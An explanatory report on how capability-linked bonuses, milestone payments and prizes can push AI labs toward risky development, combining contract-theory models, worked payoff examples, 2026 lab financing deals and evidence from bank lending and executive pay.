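# How bonuses, prizes and contract payments affect AI capability development

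## Which payments depend on what an AI system can do?

With a bonus, prize or milestone payment, someone promises money in advance and owes it only if a stated result comes about. Such promises are common in the AI industry. The companies that develop the most advanced AI systems, usually called AI labs, include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026), which describes the prospectus the company filed in October before a planned public share sale. Labs raise much of their money from investors, who often attach conditions to it, and the labs also attach conditions to what they pay staff and suppliers.

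The conditions on a payment change what a lab has reason to do. Suppose a lab receives $1 billion once its model passes a certain score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks researchers use to compare AI systems. The lab then has a reason to raise the model's score by any means the contract allows or does not address. If the same $1 billion depends on opening a data centre, the lab has a reason to build one.

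Economists call the party that pays the principal, and the party that does the work, and knows more about how it was done, the agent. When an investor funds a lab, the investor is the principal and the lab is the agent. (This meaning is unrelated to "AI agents", which are programs that carry out tasks on their own.) *Contract Theory* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' introduction to the work that won Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström that year's economics prize, explains that this relationship becomes difficult only when the two parties' interests differ and the principal cannot fully observe what the agent does. If a lab wanted exactly what its investors wanted, or if investors could watch every decision about training and testing, a fixed payment would be enough. Since neither is true, principals pay for results they can see.

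### Five payment relations

Money for AI development passes between principals and agents in five main relations.

An investor pays a lab in exchange for shares or a right to repayment. Large investments often come in parts called tranches, which the investor releases separately and often on a condition. For example, Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* reported that Amazon has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $15 billion in tranches of $5 billion, each tied to a computing-capacity milestone.

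When a government pays a lab for research or a finished system, it usually uses milestone payments, which fall due when the lab reaches a stated result, often by a deadline. For example, a defence ministry might pay a fixed sum if a translation model reaches an agreed accuracy by June. Governments also use early results to decide whether to fund later work. *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (2026), a theoretical paper on paying for research, gives the example of America's Seed Fund, a US programme that by default funds a feasibility phase first, then funds development only for projects that pass it.

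A lab pays its staff in salary, bonuses and shares. Promised shares normally vest, meaning the employee owns them only after working at the lab for a set time or once other conditions are met. A researcher with a four-year grant might receive a quarter of it after each year.

Labs also pay data suppliers, the firms and individuals who write examples, correct a model's answers or compose test questions. The result a lab wants is usually hard to measure directly, so it pays for a proxy, a measurable substitute. For example, a lab that wants truthful answers in its training data might pay for each answer that reviewers rate highly, using the rating as a proxy for truth.

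Finally, a sponsor can offer a prize, a sum promised in advance to whoever first or best meets a published standard. ARC Prize, for example, offers prizes for AI systems that solve abstract puzzles. The sponsor doesn't have to choose beforehand who will do the work, and entrants who lose bear their own costs.

A lab is an agent towards its investors and a principal towards its employees, so it can pass investors' conditions on to employees. If $10 billion from an investor depends on sales, executives have a reason to write sales targets or launch dates into the bonuses of people who never saw the investment contract. Principals can also have several aims at once. According to Hindustan Times, Amazon and Google hold stakes in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it. A cloud company that makes its financing of a lab depend on new data centres may care as much about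 its cloud business as about the value of its stake.

### Five kinds of trigger

A payment trigger is the event or measurement that makes a payment due, such as a passing score on an agreed programming test. The triggers in AI contracts and pay packages fall into five kinds. The conditions in the table are invented examples.

| Kind of trigger | A condition of this kind | What an outsider could check |
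|---|---|---|
| Capability | A model solves 80 per cent of an agreed set of programming tasks | A test run, given access to the model and tasks it has not met before |
| Revenue | The lab's yearly sales pass $50 billion | Invoices, bank records, audited accounts |
| Computing capacity | A one-gigawatt data centre starts operating | Power readings, delivery records, a site visit |
| Share price or valuation | The company's value stays above $1 trillion for six months | Exchange prices, or the price in the latest private funding round |
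| Time served | A researcher is still employed after a year | Employment records |

Only the first row describes a capability payment, meaning one triggered by what an AI system can do. The public wording of a deal does not always make the kind of trigger clear. Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (April 2026) reported that $30 billion of Google's money would follow if Anthropic hit "performance targets", which might suggest tests of its models. But the contracts that Anthropic filed six months later set revenue targets, with the figures blacked out, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026). Some payments cannot be classified at all. GeekWire's *How Amazon's $50B OpenAI deal actually works* reports that one of the events that would oblige Amazon to invest a further $35 billion in OpenAI appears in the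 public filing only as a "Mandatory Funding Event", with its definition removed.

The other four kinds of trigger can still reward capability indirectly, some much more than others.

Payments tied to computing capacity probably have the closest link to capability, because labs use so much of that capacity for research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimated that at least $5.93 billion of Anthropic's $8.95 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude, and at most 27 per cent went on serving paying customers. These bounds come from accounting categories, and Anthropic does not disclose how it divides its capacity between uses. Even so, a payment that rewards a lab for bringing chips into operation mostly pays for the means of building stronger models.

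A lab has more choice in how to meet a revenue target. Customers pay for what a system can do, so a better model can help it sell more, but so can lower prices or a larger sales force. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's revenue rose about 14-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while its research and development spending rose about fivefold and its sales and marketing spending about 16-fold. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) sees a much closer connection between revenue and capability. On his reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI systems do the work of improving AI systems, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. This is one commentator's interpretation of a long legal document, but if he is right, a revenue target gives Anthropic a reason to automate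 AI research even if the contract never mentions research.

An AI lab's share price depends largely on investors' guesses about its future capability and the profit that might bring. It also depends on many things the lab does not control. The Royal Swedish Academy's introduction says that, in general, pay linked to a company's own share price rewards managers for good luck and punishes them for bad luck, and that it is better to compare the price with those of similar firms. In a year when investors bid up every AI company, a target based only on a lab's own valuation could trigger a payment to a lab that had fallen behind.

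Time served is the one payment trigger with almost no direct tie to capability, but shares that vest with time are worth more if the lab does well. In a model that Holmström published in 1982, employees on fixed salaries work hard to build a reputation, because other employers can see good performance and will pay for it later. A researcher with no bonus may therefore still gain financially from a striking result.

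### What counts as risky capability pursuit

Most work on AI capability is not especially dangerous. A capability payment for a model that reads X-rays more accurately, for example, may only have benefits. Risky capability pursuit is a narrower category with three forms.

The clearest case is a payment for building or releasing a system with a dangerous capability. Anthropic gives examples of what such capabilities might be in its prospectus, where it warns of new bioweapons and of AI evolving beyond the ability of "humans to understand and control", according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*.

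Developers may also skip safety work to meet a payment deadline. If a payment lapses on 30 June and the model needs three more weeks of testing after that, finishing the tests means losing the payment, and the people deciding whether to wait may be the ones who would lose the money.

The remaining form is overstating a result. A lab might report a benchmark score from a model that had already seen the answers, or a supplier might pass off careless work as expert work. Results can also be overstated without anyone lying. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026), a theoretical paper on bonuses for engineers who launch new products, starts from the fact that experiments are noisy, so a change that does nothing will sometimes look like an improvement. A bonus for every launch encourages engineers to run experiments, which the employer wants, but it also pays them for false positives.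 Limited liability, a cap on what the engineers can lose, restricts how much of the cost of a bad launch the employer can make them share.

A payment can affect how a lab develops AI even if it doesn't depend on what a system can do. A payment tied to a data centre deadline could lead a lab to cut corners on security, and one tied to a sales target could lead it to rush a release. Claims about what a payment leads people to do therefore need their own evidence, beyond the terms of the payment.

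### Why someone else must be able to check

A payment trigger is useful only if a third party can establish whether it has occurred. The payer and the lab may both know privately that a model falls short of what the lab promised, but if they disagree in public, a court or arbitrator has to settle the matter and can act only on facts it can confirm.

If the payer relies on the agent's word, a bonus gives the agent no reason to do the work. With a bonus of *w* and work that costs *c*, an agent who works, succeeds and reports success ends up with *w* − *c*, while one who does nothing and reports success ends up with *w*. Since *c* is more than zero, the second agent always does better, and a larger bonus doesn't help because it adds the same amount to both outcomes. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) derives the same result in a model of paid AI programs, in which an agent offered an unverified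 bonus always reports success and the payer gets no effort in return. If only a confirmed success earns the bonus, and the work succeeds with probability *p*, the agent gains from working whenever *p* × *w* is larger than *c*. A $10 million bonus with an even chance of success is then enough to get the agent to spend $4 million on the work. The model assumes an agent with no scruples and no reputation to lose, which is too harsh a picture of most labs, but a contract also has to work when the agent is like this.

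Revenue comes close to meeting this standard. Many of Anthropic's customers pay by the token, the small unit of text, code or image that a model reads or writes, so there is a metered record of sales. Auditors examine the accounts, and a company that sells shares to the public in the United States must file them with the market regulator. Investors that run cloud marketplaces can also check part of the total against their own books. Such marketplaces brought in 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). A contract that paid on "profit" without saying which kind would invite a lawsuit, because different measures can give very different results. For those same six months Anthropic reported an operating loss of $693 million and a net loss of $80.7 billion. Most of the gap came from an accounting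 rule that records a rise in the company's own valuation as a loss on its convertible notes, which are loans that investors can swap for shares.

Capability is harder to verify, partly because good tests are expensive. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) considers a user who pays an AI service by results but cannot see how capable the assigned model is. A more thorough evaluation helps the user target the payment better, but the user has to pay for it. The paper suggests starting with a cheap check and inspecting further only if the first result justifies it.

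For narrow tasks, the payer can sometimes build the check into the work. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) studies people whom a lab pays to correct an AI system's output. As the system improves, careful reading seldom finds a real mistake, and the bonus needed to keep people reading grows without limit. The remedy is to plant known errors in a random share ρ of the tasks. In the paper's model, a worker's best level of effort is then ρ × μ(*b*), where μ(*b*) depends on the bonus *b*. The system's own error rate doesn't appear in this formula, so the payer can buy more care with a larger bonus however good the system becomes. The method works because the payer already knows the right answers to the planted items, but a sponsor paying for a capability that no system has yet shown rarely has known answers to check against.

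Research is even harder to specify in a contract. Gibbons and Henderson (2016) observe that the drug company Merck asked its scientists to behave almost like academics, and that it took many years to work out what this meant in practice. They argue that when nobody can specify the right actions in advance, formal contracts based on objective measures typically cannot motivate those actions, so employers rely on informal agreements and personal judgement. Much of what a lab wants from a good researcher, including the decision to report a worrying test result, cannot be specified in advance.

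When a contract cannot describe an outcome precisely, it can instead name who decides, a central idea in Hart's work on incomplete contracts. OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest early investor, tried this with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined level at which AI matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, which an independent panel would have decided (iClarified, 2026). On 27 February 2026 the companies said that the definition and the process were unchanged. Two months later they amended the agreement, and OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership* states that its revenue-share payments to Microsoft now run through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison (2026), a software developer who had followed the AGI clause, took those words to mean that it no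 longer applied, and iClarified also reported its removal. An accountant can check the revenue, date and cap that now determine what OpenAI owes Microsoft.

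## Why can a capability payment reward risk?

A capability payment can reward risk in two ways. First, a payer can usually measure only part of the work it wants, so people spend more of their time on that part and neglect the rest, which may include safety testing. Second, a lab collects the payment if a risky shortcut works, while other people bear most of the harm if it causes an accident. Economists developed both arguments between the 1970s and the 1990s with teachers, builders and indebted companies in mind, and simple arithmetic can show how each applies to an AI lab.

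### Work that earns no bonus

In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr called it a folly for organisations to reward one kind of behaviour while hoping for another. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the problem its standard economic form. They began with a dispute over whether American schools should pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills tested and give up on curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Some teachers even cheated, including one in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography classes answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

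Workers have limited time and attention, so when a payer raises the bonus for one task, they give up more potential earnings for each hour they spend on other tasks. A bonus therefore affects which work people do as well as how much they do.

Suppose an AI team has 100 hours to divide between capability work, which a benchmark measures, and safety work, which nobody measures. If it spends *c* hours on capability and *s* hours on safety, the result is worth 10√*c* + 10√*s* to the payer. Because of the square roots, each extra hour on the same kind of work adds less than the hour before. An even split is worth about 141. Now suppose the payer offers a bonus that rises with *c* and pays nothing for *s*. Each hour the team spends on safety reduces its bonus, so it spends all 100 hours on capability and the payer gets a result worth 100. The last hour of capability work added about 0.5, whereas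 a first hour of safety work would have added 10.

A fixed salary could produce more value even if the team worked much less. Salaried staff gain nothing by favouring one task, so they have no reason to refuse the split the payer asks for. Fifty hours divided evenly are worth 10√25 + 10√25 = 100, which matches what the team working for the bonus produces in 100 hours. A salaried team that works more than 50 hours therefore produces more. This assumes that people will do some work without a bonus, and Holmström and Milgrom assume that workers may enjoy their work up to a point.

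In their best-known example, which gives a stronger result, a homeowner hires a builder and wants the job finished on time, which is easy to measure, but also wants courtesy, attention to detail and good advice, which are not. If the job is worthless to the homeowner without the unmeasured part, any bonus for punctuality would draw all of the builder's attention to punctuality and leave the homeowner with nothing of value. Among contracts that pay a fixed sum plus an amount proportional to the measured result, the best one therefore has no bonus at all, even if the builder doesn't mind financial risk. The AI team's case is milder, because the payer still gets 100 when nobody works on safety. It would match the builder's case if the payer were, say, a hospital that might be unable to use the model at all without the safety work.

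Holmström and Milgrom use this result to explain why bonuses and penalties tied to deadlines are common in commercial construction but rare in home remodelling, where delays are frequent and can be very disruptive. Their explanation is that commercial buildings are more standardised, so the buyer can specify and check quality, and the builder can't finish early by doing poor work. By the same reasoning, a deadline in an AI contract is fairly safe when the payer can test everything it cares about, as it might by running a translation model on its own documents. A deadline is more dangerous when much of the value lies in internal testing that only the lab can see.

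For a worker who doesn't mind financial risk, their formula for the best bonus comes down to a subtraction:

best bonus = *B*₁ − *k* × *B*₂

Here *B*₁ is the value to the payer of one more hour of measured work, *B*₂ is the value of one more hour of unmeasured work, and *k* is the number of unmeasured hours that each extra measured hour displaces. Suppose *B*₁ is $100 and *B*₂ is $150. If measured work displaces no unmeasured work, *k* is zero and the payer should offer the full $100. If each measured hour displaces half an unmeasured hour, the best bonus drops to $25. If it displaces a whole hour, the formula gives minus $50, so the payer would want to discourage the measured work.

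*k* can also be negative, which means that capability work makes safety work easier. A bonus for capability then brings more of both, and the best bonus is above $100. This could sometimes happen in AI development, because the two kinds of research overlap. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that they are hard to tell apart and that legitimate safety research can advance capability. The claim that a capability payment drives out safety work is therefore stronger for tasks that only use up time, such as a last round of testing before release, than for research that also improves the model.

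A proxy can cause trouble even when the worker has only one task. In *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, Baker (1992) showed that a contract based on a proxy generally fails to produce the best incentives, and that the size of the failure depends on how the proxy relates to the payer's real objective. For example, a test of whether a model's computer programs run is a good measure if the payer only wants working programs, but a poor one if the payer also wants them to be secure against hackers.

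In a survey of research on pay, Prendergast (1999) predicted from this work that employers will typically avoid explicit performance contracts in complex jobs, where people have many chances to shift their effort. AI research is such a job, so if the prediction is right, a lab should be reluctant to pay its own researchers for each benchmark point gained, whatever conditions its investors attach to their funding.

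### Losses that fall on others

A lab that doesn't bear the cost of its own accidents may take too much risk, even if the payer can watch every hour of its work. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, analysed the costs, including those of risk-taking, that arise when a company uses money from outside lenders and shareholders. Suppose a company has assets of $100 million and debts of $90 million, and its owners consider a gamble with an even chance of gaining $50 million or losing $60 million. On average the gamble loses $5 million. But the owners can lose only their own $10 million, and the lenders bear the other $50 million of the loss, so the owners gain $20 million on average.

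Limited liability protects the owners here. Without it, a payer could rent a project to an agent for a fixed fee and let the agent keep everything the project earned. The agent would then bear every consequence and need no bonus. *Incentive Contracting under Limited Liability* (Park, 1995) examines performance bonuses as an alternative when limited liability rules out such a rental contract.

Innes (1990), in *Limited liability and incentive contracting with ex-ante action choices*, asked which contract would draw the most effort from an agent with limited liability. If nothing else restricts the contract's form, the answer is an all-or-nothing contract, under which the agent receives all the proceeds if they exceed some threshold and nothing otherwise. A milestone payment has a similar shape. Unlike the agent in this theory, who chooses only how hard to work, a lab also chooses how much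 risk to take.

An all-or-nothing payment can make risk attractive. Suppose a lab receives a payment if its model scores at least 80 on a benchmark. One training method always produces a score of 78. Another produces 70 or 82 with equal chance, for an average of 76. The second method has a lower average, but it is the only one that can earn the payment.

The same reasoning applies to accidents. Let *p* be the chance that a lab meets a milestone, *B* the payment for meeting it, *a* the chance of an accident and *L* the loss the lab itself would bear. The lab's expected payoff is *pB* − *aL*. As an invented example, suppose the payment is $1 billion, and an accident would cost the lab $2 billion and society $20 billion, including the lab's loss. The milestone is also worth $1 billion to society. The lab can take a careful path or a fast one.

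| | Careful path | Fast path |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of meeting the milestone (*p*) | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Chance of an accident (*a*) | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| What the lab expects | $0.40bn − $0.02bn = $0.38bn | $0.70bn − $0.10bn = $0.60bn |
| What society expects | $0.40bn − $0.20bn = $0.20bn | $0.70bn − $1.00bn = −$0.30bn |

The lab chooses the fast path, which leaves society worse off than if nobody had attempted the milestone. The payment doesn't count as a gain or loss to society, because it only moves money from the payer to the lab.

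The fast path raises the chance of payment by 0.3 and the chance of an accident by 0.04, so the lab prefers it as long as 0.3 × *B* is larger than 0.04 × *L*. If the payment is $1 billion, the two sides are equal when *L* is $7.5 billion, and the lab chooses the careful path when *L* is higher. If *L* is $8 billion, the careful path is worth $0.32 billion to the lab and the fast path is worth $0.30 billion.

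Only the ratio of *L* to *B* matters, so the same calculation applies to a person. A manager with a $2 million bonus would choose the careful path only if an accident would cost them more than $15 million. A smaller payment can also make the careful path better for the lab. If the lab stands to lose $2 billion, the payment would have to be below about $267 million.

The fast path can also be the better choice for society. If the accident cost society $5 billion instead of $20 billion, the fast path would be worth $0.45 billion and the careful one $0.35 billion. With these probabilities, the lab's interest conflicts with society's only when the full harm is more than $7.5 billion and the lab's share of it is less than $7.5 billion.

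A lab's share might be small for several reasons. A lab with $5 billion cannot pay for $20 billion of damage, whatever a court orders. Even a rich lab may never have to pay, because victims can't always show who harmed them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that private companies have weaker incentives to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace to their source. A lab that is about to run out of money has almost nothing to lose, so *L* is close to zero and nearly any increase in *p* is worth taking.

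Deadlines affect the lab's chance of being paid. Suppose the careful path would also have a 0.7 chance of success if the lab had six more months. With no deadline, and if the lab didn't mind waiting, the careful path would be worth $0.68 billion to it and the fast path $0.60 billion, so it would choose the careful path. The deadline cuts the careful path's chance of payment to 0.4, which makes the fast path worth more. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) contrasts a deadline, which limits how late a capability may arrive, with a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe. If safety work proves difficult, development takes longer under a ceiling, but a payment deadline stays the same, so the lab either loses the money or accepts more risk.

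The example makes strong assumptions. The lab cares only about the average outcome, so it values a certain $1 billion and an even chance of $2 billion equally. Both paths cost the same, the lab faces the choice once, and it keeps the payment even if an accident follows. It also knows the true probabilities. This is probably the least realistic assumption, because nobody has a reliable figure for the chance of a serious AI accident. A lab that wants the money may persuade itself that the fast path is safer than it is. If it believes the fast path's accident risk is 0.02 instead of 0.05, the loss it would have to face from an accident to change its mind rises from $7.5 billion to $30 billion. Even a lab that had to pay for all $20 billion of harm would then take the fast path.

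### Where the probabilities come from

The example assumes a value for each probability. In several papers from 2026, economists instead derive the speed and danger of AI development from how labs divide their resources.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. Most of the paper's results concern competition, including the finding that firms may keep racing even when they expect to lose from it. The paper also finds that giving each firm more resources always brings the expected arrival date forward, but can raise or lower risk depending on the size of the market. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, explains that when there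 are few firms, extra resources may let them do more safety work alongside capability work. A lab can therefore spend money it receives in advance on safety work, but it can't use a payment that depends on a later result to fund testing before that result, unless it can borrow against the payment.

Gan's paper on computing power models a single lab that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and serving customers. In the reference case, these take 50, 5 and 45 per cent. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which lasts 18 months at full speed. Operating a powerful model creates danger that grows with every month of use, and training a stronger one creates further danger. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both dangers from then on.

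In this model, safety work does not delay any capability milestone if the extra computing power it needs is diverted from serving customers. In a scenario where full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, moving computing power from customers to safety early in the period cuts that chance to 51 per cent. In a milder scenario, it falls from 25 to 14 per cent. Gan stresses that these figures come from assumed scenarios and are not estimates of real risk. The model's decision-maker is also a regulator trying to minimise danger, rather than a lab seeking a payment. Still, the result suggests that a capability deadline puts the most pressure on safety when the lab can't take resources from anywhere else. A lab that must also meet a revenue target will find it harder to take computing power from its customers.

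Slower development keeps each dangerous model in operation for more months, so it isn't safer in itself. A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), applies the same model of development to competing labs that each bear only part of the danger they create. In that model, a year of safety research at the reference rate cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. If labs learn nothing from safety research, however, slowing down increases the total danger at every level of research spending Gan considers. The careful path in the *pB* − *aL* example is safer only if the lab uses its extra time to learn about safety.

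These models are not based on data from real accidents, and adding competitors can change their conclusions. For example, *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that rivalry can lead firms to release a system too early, but can also lead them to wait and learn from another firm's experiment.

### Why a lab might still choose the careful path

An accident can cost a lab much more than fines and compensation. If investors value a lab at $1 trillion and an accident takes 1 per cent off that value, the owners lose $10 billion, which is more than the $7.5 billion needed to make them careful in the example. A lab worth $20 billion would have to lose over a third of its value to reach $7.5 billion. Reputation may therefore restrain a large, established lab more than a small one.

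The risk also depends on who owns the reputation. Holmström and Milgrom note that fast-food franchisees, who own their outlets, keep at least 90 per cent of sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned outlets typically receive no explicit bonus for sales or profit. A franchisee has a reason to protect the outlet's long-term value and might even be too cautious without a strong reward for selling. A manager on commission would have less reason to protect that value, because it belongs to the company. Similarly, a capability payment to a whole lab is probably less dangerous than a proportionate bonus for one manager, who can take the money and leave before any damage to the lab's reputation appears.

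Customers can punish a lab by leaving. A bank whose AI system leaks account details will look for another supplier, and other banks may follow. This threat works well against failures that customers notice and suffer from themselves, but much less well when the victims are other people. For example, if criminals use a model to write convincing fraudulent messages, the model's paying customers may see no fault in it.

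Many researchers also care about safety even when no one pays them to. Suppose the team with 100 hours is paid a bonus in proportion to the value of its capability work, and cares about the value of its safety work one-third as much as it cares about the bonus. It will spend 10 hours on safety and 90 on capability, which is worth about 126 to the payer, compared with 100 if it did no safety work. If the payer doubles the bonus, safety work falls to about 3 hours and the total value to 115. The team's concern for safety reduces the damage, but a large enough bonus can outweigh that concern.

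Some economists and management scholars doubt that we can predict people's behaviour from payment terms alone. Malcomson (2010), in *Do Managers with Limited Liability Take More Risky Decisions?*, agrees that individuals who don't mind risk will take more of it when their losses are capped. But managers under contract may not, if they must first make an effort to learn about their options. The employer's best response to limited liability is to pay more for outcomes that good decisions make relatively likely, and this can offset the incentive to take risks. The example above has no such correction, because the payment is the same however the lab reached the milestone.

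Others defend the kind of reward that Kerr criticised. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, argue that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and may sensibly pay for one while hoping for the other. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) criticises researchers for treating bonuses as the whole of a reward system, when companies have other ways of influencing staff. A lab might pay for capability and rely on professional standards, managers' judgement or a separate safety team for the rest. This is reasonable if those influences are strong enough to counteract the bonus, which is difficult for an outsider to judge.

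Paying for each success may also be a poor way to get new capabilities. Gustavo Manso made this argument in "Motivating Innovation" (*Journal of Finance*, 2011). In his model, an agent works over two periods and can use a familiar method or try a new one of unknown value. An early failure with the new method is useful because it shows what to do next. The contracts that best motivate innovation therefore tolerate or even reward early failure and pay for later success. Job security and prompt feedback also help.

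A simplified example shows why. A team works for two years, and the familiar method succeeds half the time in each. A new method has a 40 per cent chance of being sound, in which case it always succeeds, and otherwise it never does. If the team tries the new method first and returns to the familiar one after a failure, it can expect 0.4 successes in the first year and 0.7 in the second, or 1.1 in total. The familiar method alone gives 1.0. But suppose the new method takes extra effort that the team values at $15,000. With a bonus of $100,000 for each success, trying it raises the team's expected pay by only $10,000, so the team doesn't bother. If the payer instead offers nothing for the first year and $140,000 for a success in the second, trying the new method raises expected pay from $70,000 to $98,000, and the team goes ahead. The payer expects to pay slightly less than before and gets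 more successes. (The example leaves out the chance that the team does nothing in the first year, which Manso's model allows for.)

A lab that keeps its funding after a failed training run has less reason to rush the next one or exaggerate its results. But Manso's theory is about failed experiments, which teach the payer something and harm nobody else, so it gives no reason to tolerate accidents. Tolerating both in a contract would encourage exploration but also lower *L*, making the fast path more attractive. A payer who wants to follow Manso's advice therefore needs to see how the lab did the work, as well as what it achieved, to tell an honest failure from a careless one.

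## Have bonuses made people take more risk in other fields?

Bonuses have led people to take more risk in some jobs and to experiment less in others. Researchers still disagree about the role of bonuses in the best-known case, the bank failures of 2008. The clearest evidence comes from lending, because a bank records every loan its staff approve and soon learns which borrowers stop paying.

### Paying loan officers for volume

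A loan officer who earns a fee for each approval gains by approving a doubtful application, while the bank takes the loss if the borrower defaults. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015) tested the effect of such incentives on about 200 experienced loan officers in India. They had the officers assess real applications from a lender's files, whose outcomes the researchers already knew, and randomly varied how they paid for each decision. Officers who earned a fee for every approval approved more loans, and the quality of those loans fell. When officers instead earned a large bonus for each loan that had been repaid and lost money for each default, they examined applications more carefully and made more profitable choices.

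The officers also rated the same application as less risky when their pay scheme was more permissive. This supports the idea that a lab hoping for a milestone payment may underestimate the danger of its fast path. Cole and colleagues assigned the pay schemes at random, so their experiment is strong evidence that the schemes caused the difference. However, the sums were small and no real borrower's loan was at stake.

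*Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) studied real loans at one of the largest American commercial banks. In January 2005 the bank moved about half of the small-business loan officers in its New England division from a fixed salary to 80 per cent of that salary plus a bonus. The bonus formula gave half its weight to the dollars lent, a quarter to the number of loans and a quarter to speed. The researchers followed more than 130 officers and 30,000 applications over two years, and compared how lending changed among the officers who were moved and those who stayed on a fixed salary.

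Officers on the bonus made 31 per cent more loans, and their average loan was 15 per cent larger. The bank had hoped they would find new customers, but the number of applications didn't rise. The officers approved more of the applications they already had. In 17 per cent of cases they approved more money than the applicant had asked for, compared with about 3.5 per cent in the other group.

The default rate rose by 1.2 percentage points from 4.3 per cent, an increase of 28 per cent. (The paper's abstract gives 24 per cent.) Because the officers also made more loans, the number of defaults grew faster than the rate. For every 1,000 loans and 43 defaults under the old system, these estimates imply about 1,310 loans and 72 defaults under the new one.

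The extra bad loans looked no worse on paper, since borrowers in both groups had similar credit scores and were charged similar interest rates. Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that officers on the bonus ignored unfavourable "soft" information, such as doubts from interviewing the business owner. The bonus plan excluded officers if reviewers found more than 5 per cent of their approvals unsatisfactory. This quality condition didn't prevent the rise in defaults, probably because a reviewer reading a file afterwards sees little of what the officer learned in the interview.

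A statistical model fitted to the bank's 2004 loans still predicted defaults on loans handled by officers on salary, but it had no predictive power for loans handled by officers on the bonus. It failed mostly on unusually large loans, which were rare in the 2004 data.

The bank chose which officers got the new pay based on which of two personnel computer systems, left over from a merger, held their records, so the assignment wasn't random. Agarwal and Ben-David found no significant differences between the groups' applications or loans in the year before the pilot, which makes the comparison fairly convincing. Officers on the new pay also had to start looking for customers, so the study can't fully separate the effects of the two changes.

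Among the studies of bonuses, the loan study is probably the closest parallel to an AI lab. Someone deciding whether a model is ready for release also has hard information, such as test scores, and soft information, such as a tester's unease about something odd the model did. If the lab pays bonuses for releases, the study suggests that people will keep meeting the written standards but give less attention to everything else. The study's figure of 28 per cent doesn't apply to a lab, because it depends on how good that bank's screening was before and on its bonus formula.

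### Bank chief executives and the 2008 crisis

Many politicians and economists blamed the financial crisis on the way banks paid their leaders. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, tested this claim on 95 large American banks. They measured each chief executive's incentives at the end of 2006 and compared them with the bank's share returns from July 2007 to December 2008.

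Their main measure was how many dollars a chief executive gained when the bank's share price rose by 1 per cent. The median was about $500,000. Banks whose chief executives had larger stakes by this measure did worse in the crisis, although economists usually regard such stakes as a cure for bad management because the executive gains and loses along with the shareholders. A stake one standard deviation larger, a typical difference between banks, went with returns 9.6 percentage points lower, after allowing for the bank's size and earlier performance.

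Banks that paid larger cash bonuses relative to salary had lower returns in a simple comparison, but the relationship disappeared when the researchers accounted for other differences between the banks. They also did not find that share options, which can reward an executive for making the share price more volatile, led to worse results.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz also found no sign that chief executives sold their shares before the collapse. The median chief executive held shares and options worth about eight times a year's pay, and many lost fortunes. The researchers think these executives most likely took risks they believed shareholders would welcome, and misjudged how those risks would turn out.

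This may be evidence against the simplest explanation, that greedy executives knowingly wrecked their banks for a bonus. It is weaker evidence against the argument from limited liability. The researchers note earlier work suggesting that tying pay more closely to the share price could make the financial system less stable, because deposit insurance encourages shareholders to favour risk. An executive whose interests exactly matched those of shareholders would then take too much risk. The 95 banks also went through the same crisis at the same time, so a risk that was reasonable when it was taken could produce the same terrible return as a reckless one.

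Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) argue in *The Wages of Failure* that executives' pay could have encouraged risk even though they lost a lot of money. They added up what the top five executives at each of two failed investment banks, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, received from bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008. Lehman's chief executive lost about $931 million on paper as the share price fell from its peak to zero, but over those years he had also received about $461 million from selling shares and $61 million in cash bonuses.

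The Bear Stearns team took out a total of about $1.4 billion and the Lehman team about $1 billion. In 2000 their holdings had been worth roughly $800 million and $600 million, so both teams made large gains, while shareholders who kept their shares throughout lost most of their money. Neither bank recovered any of the bonuses it had paid for the record profits of earlier years.

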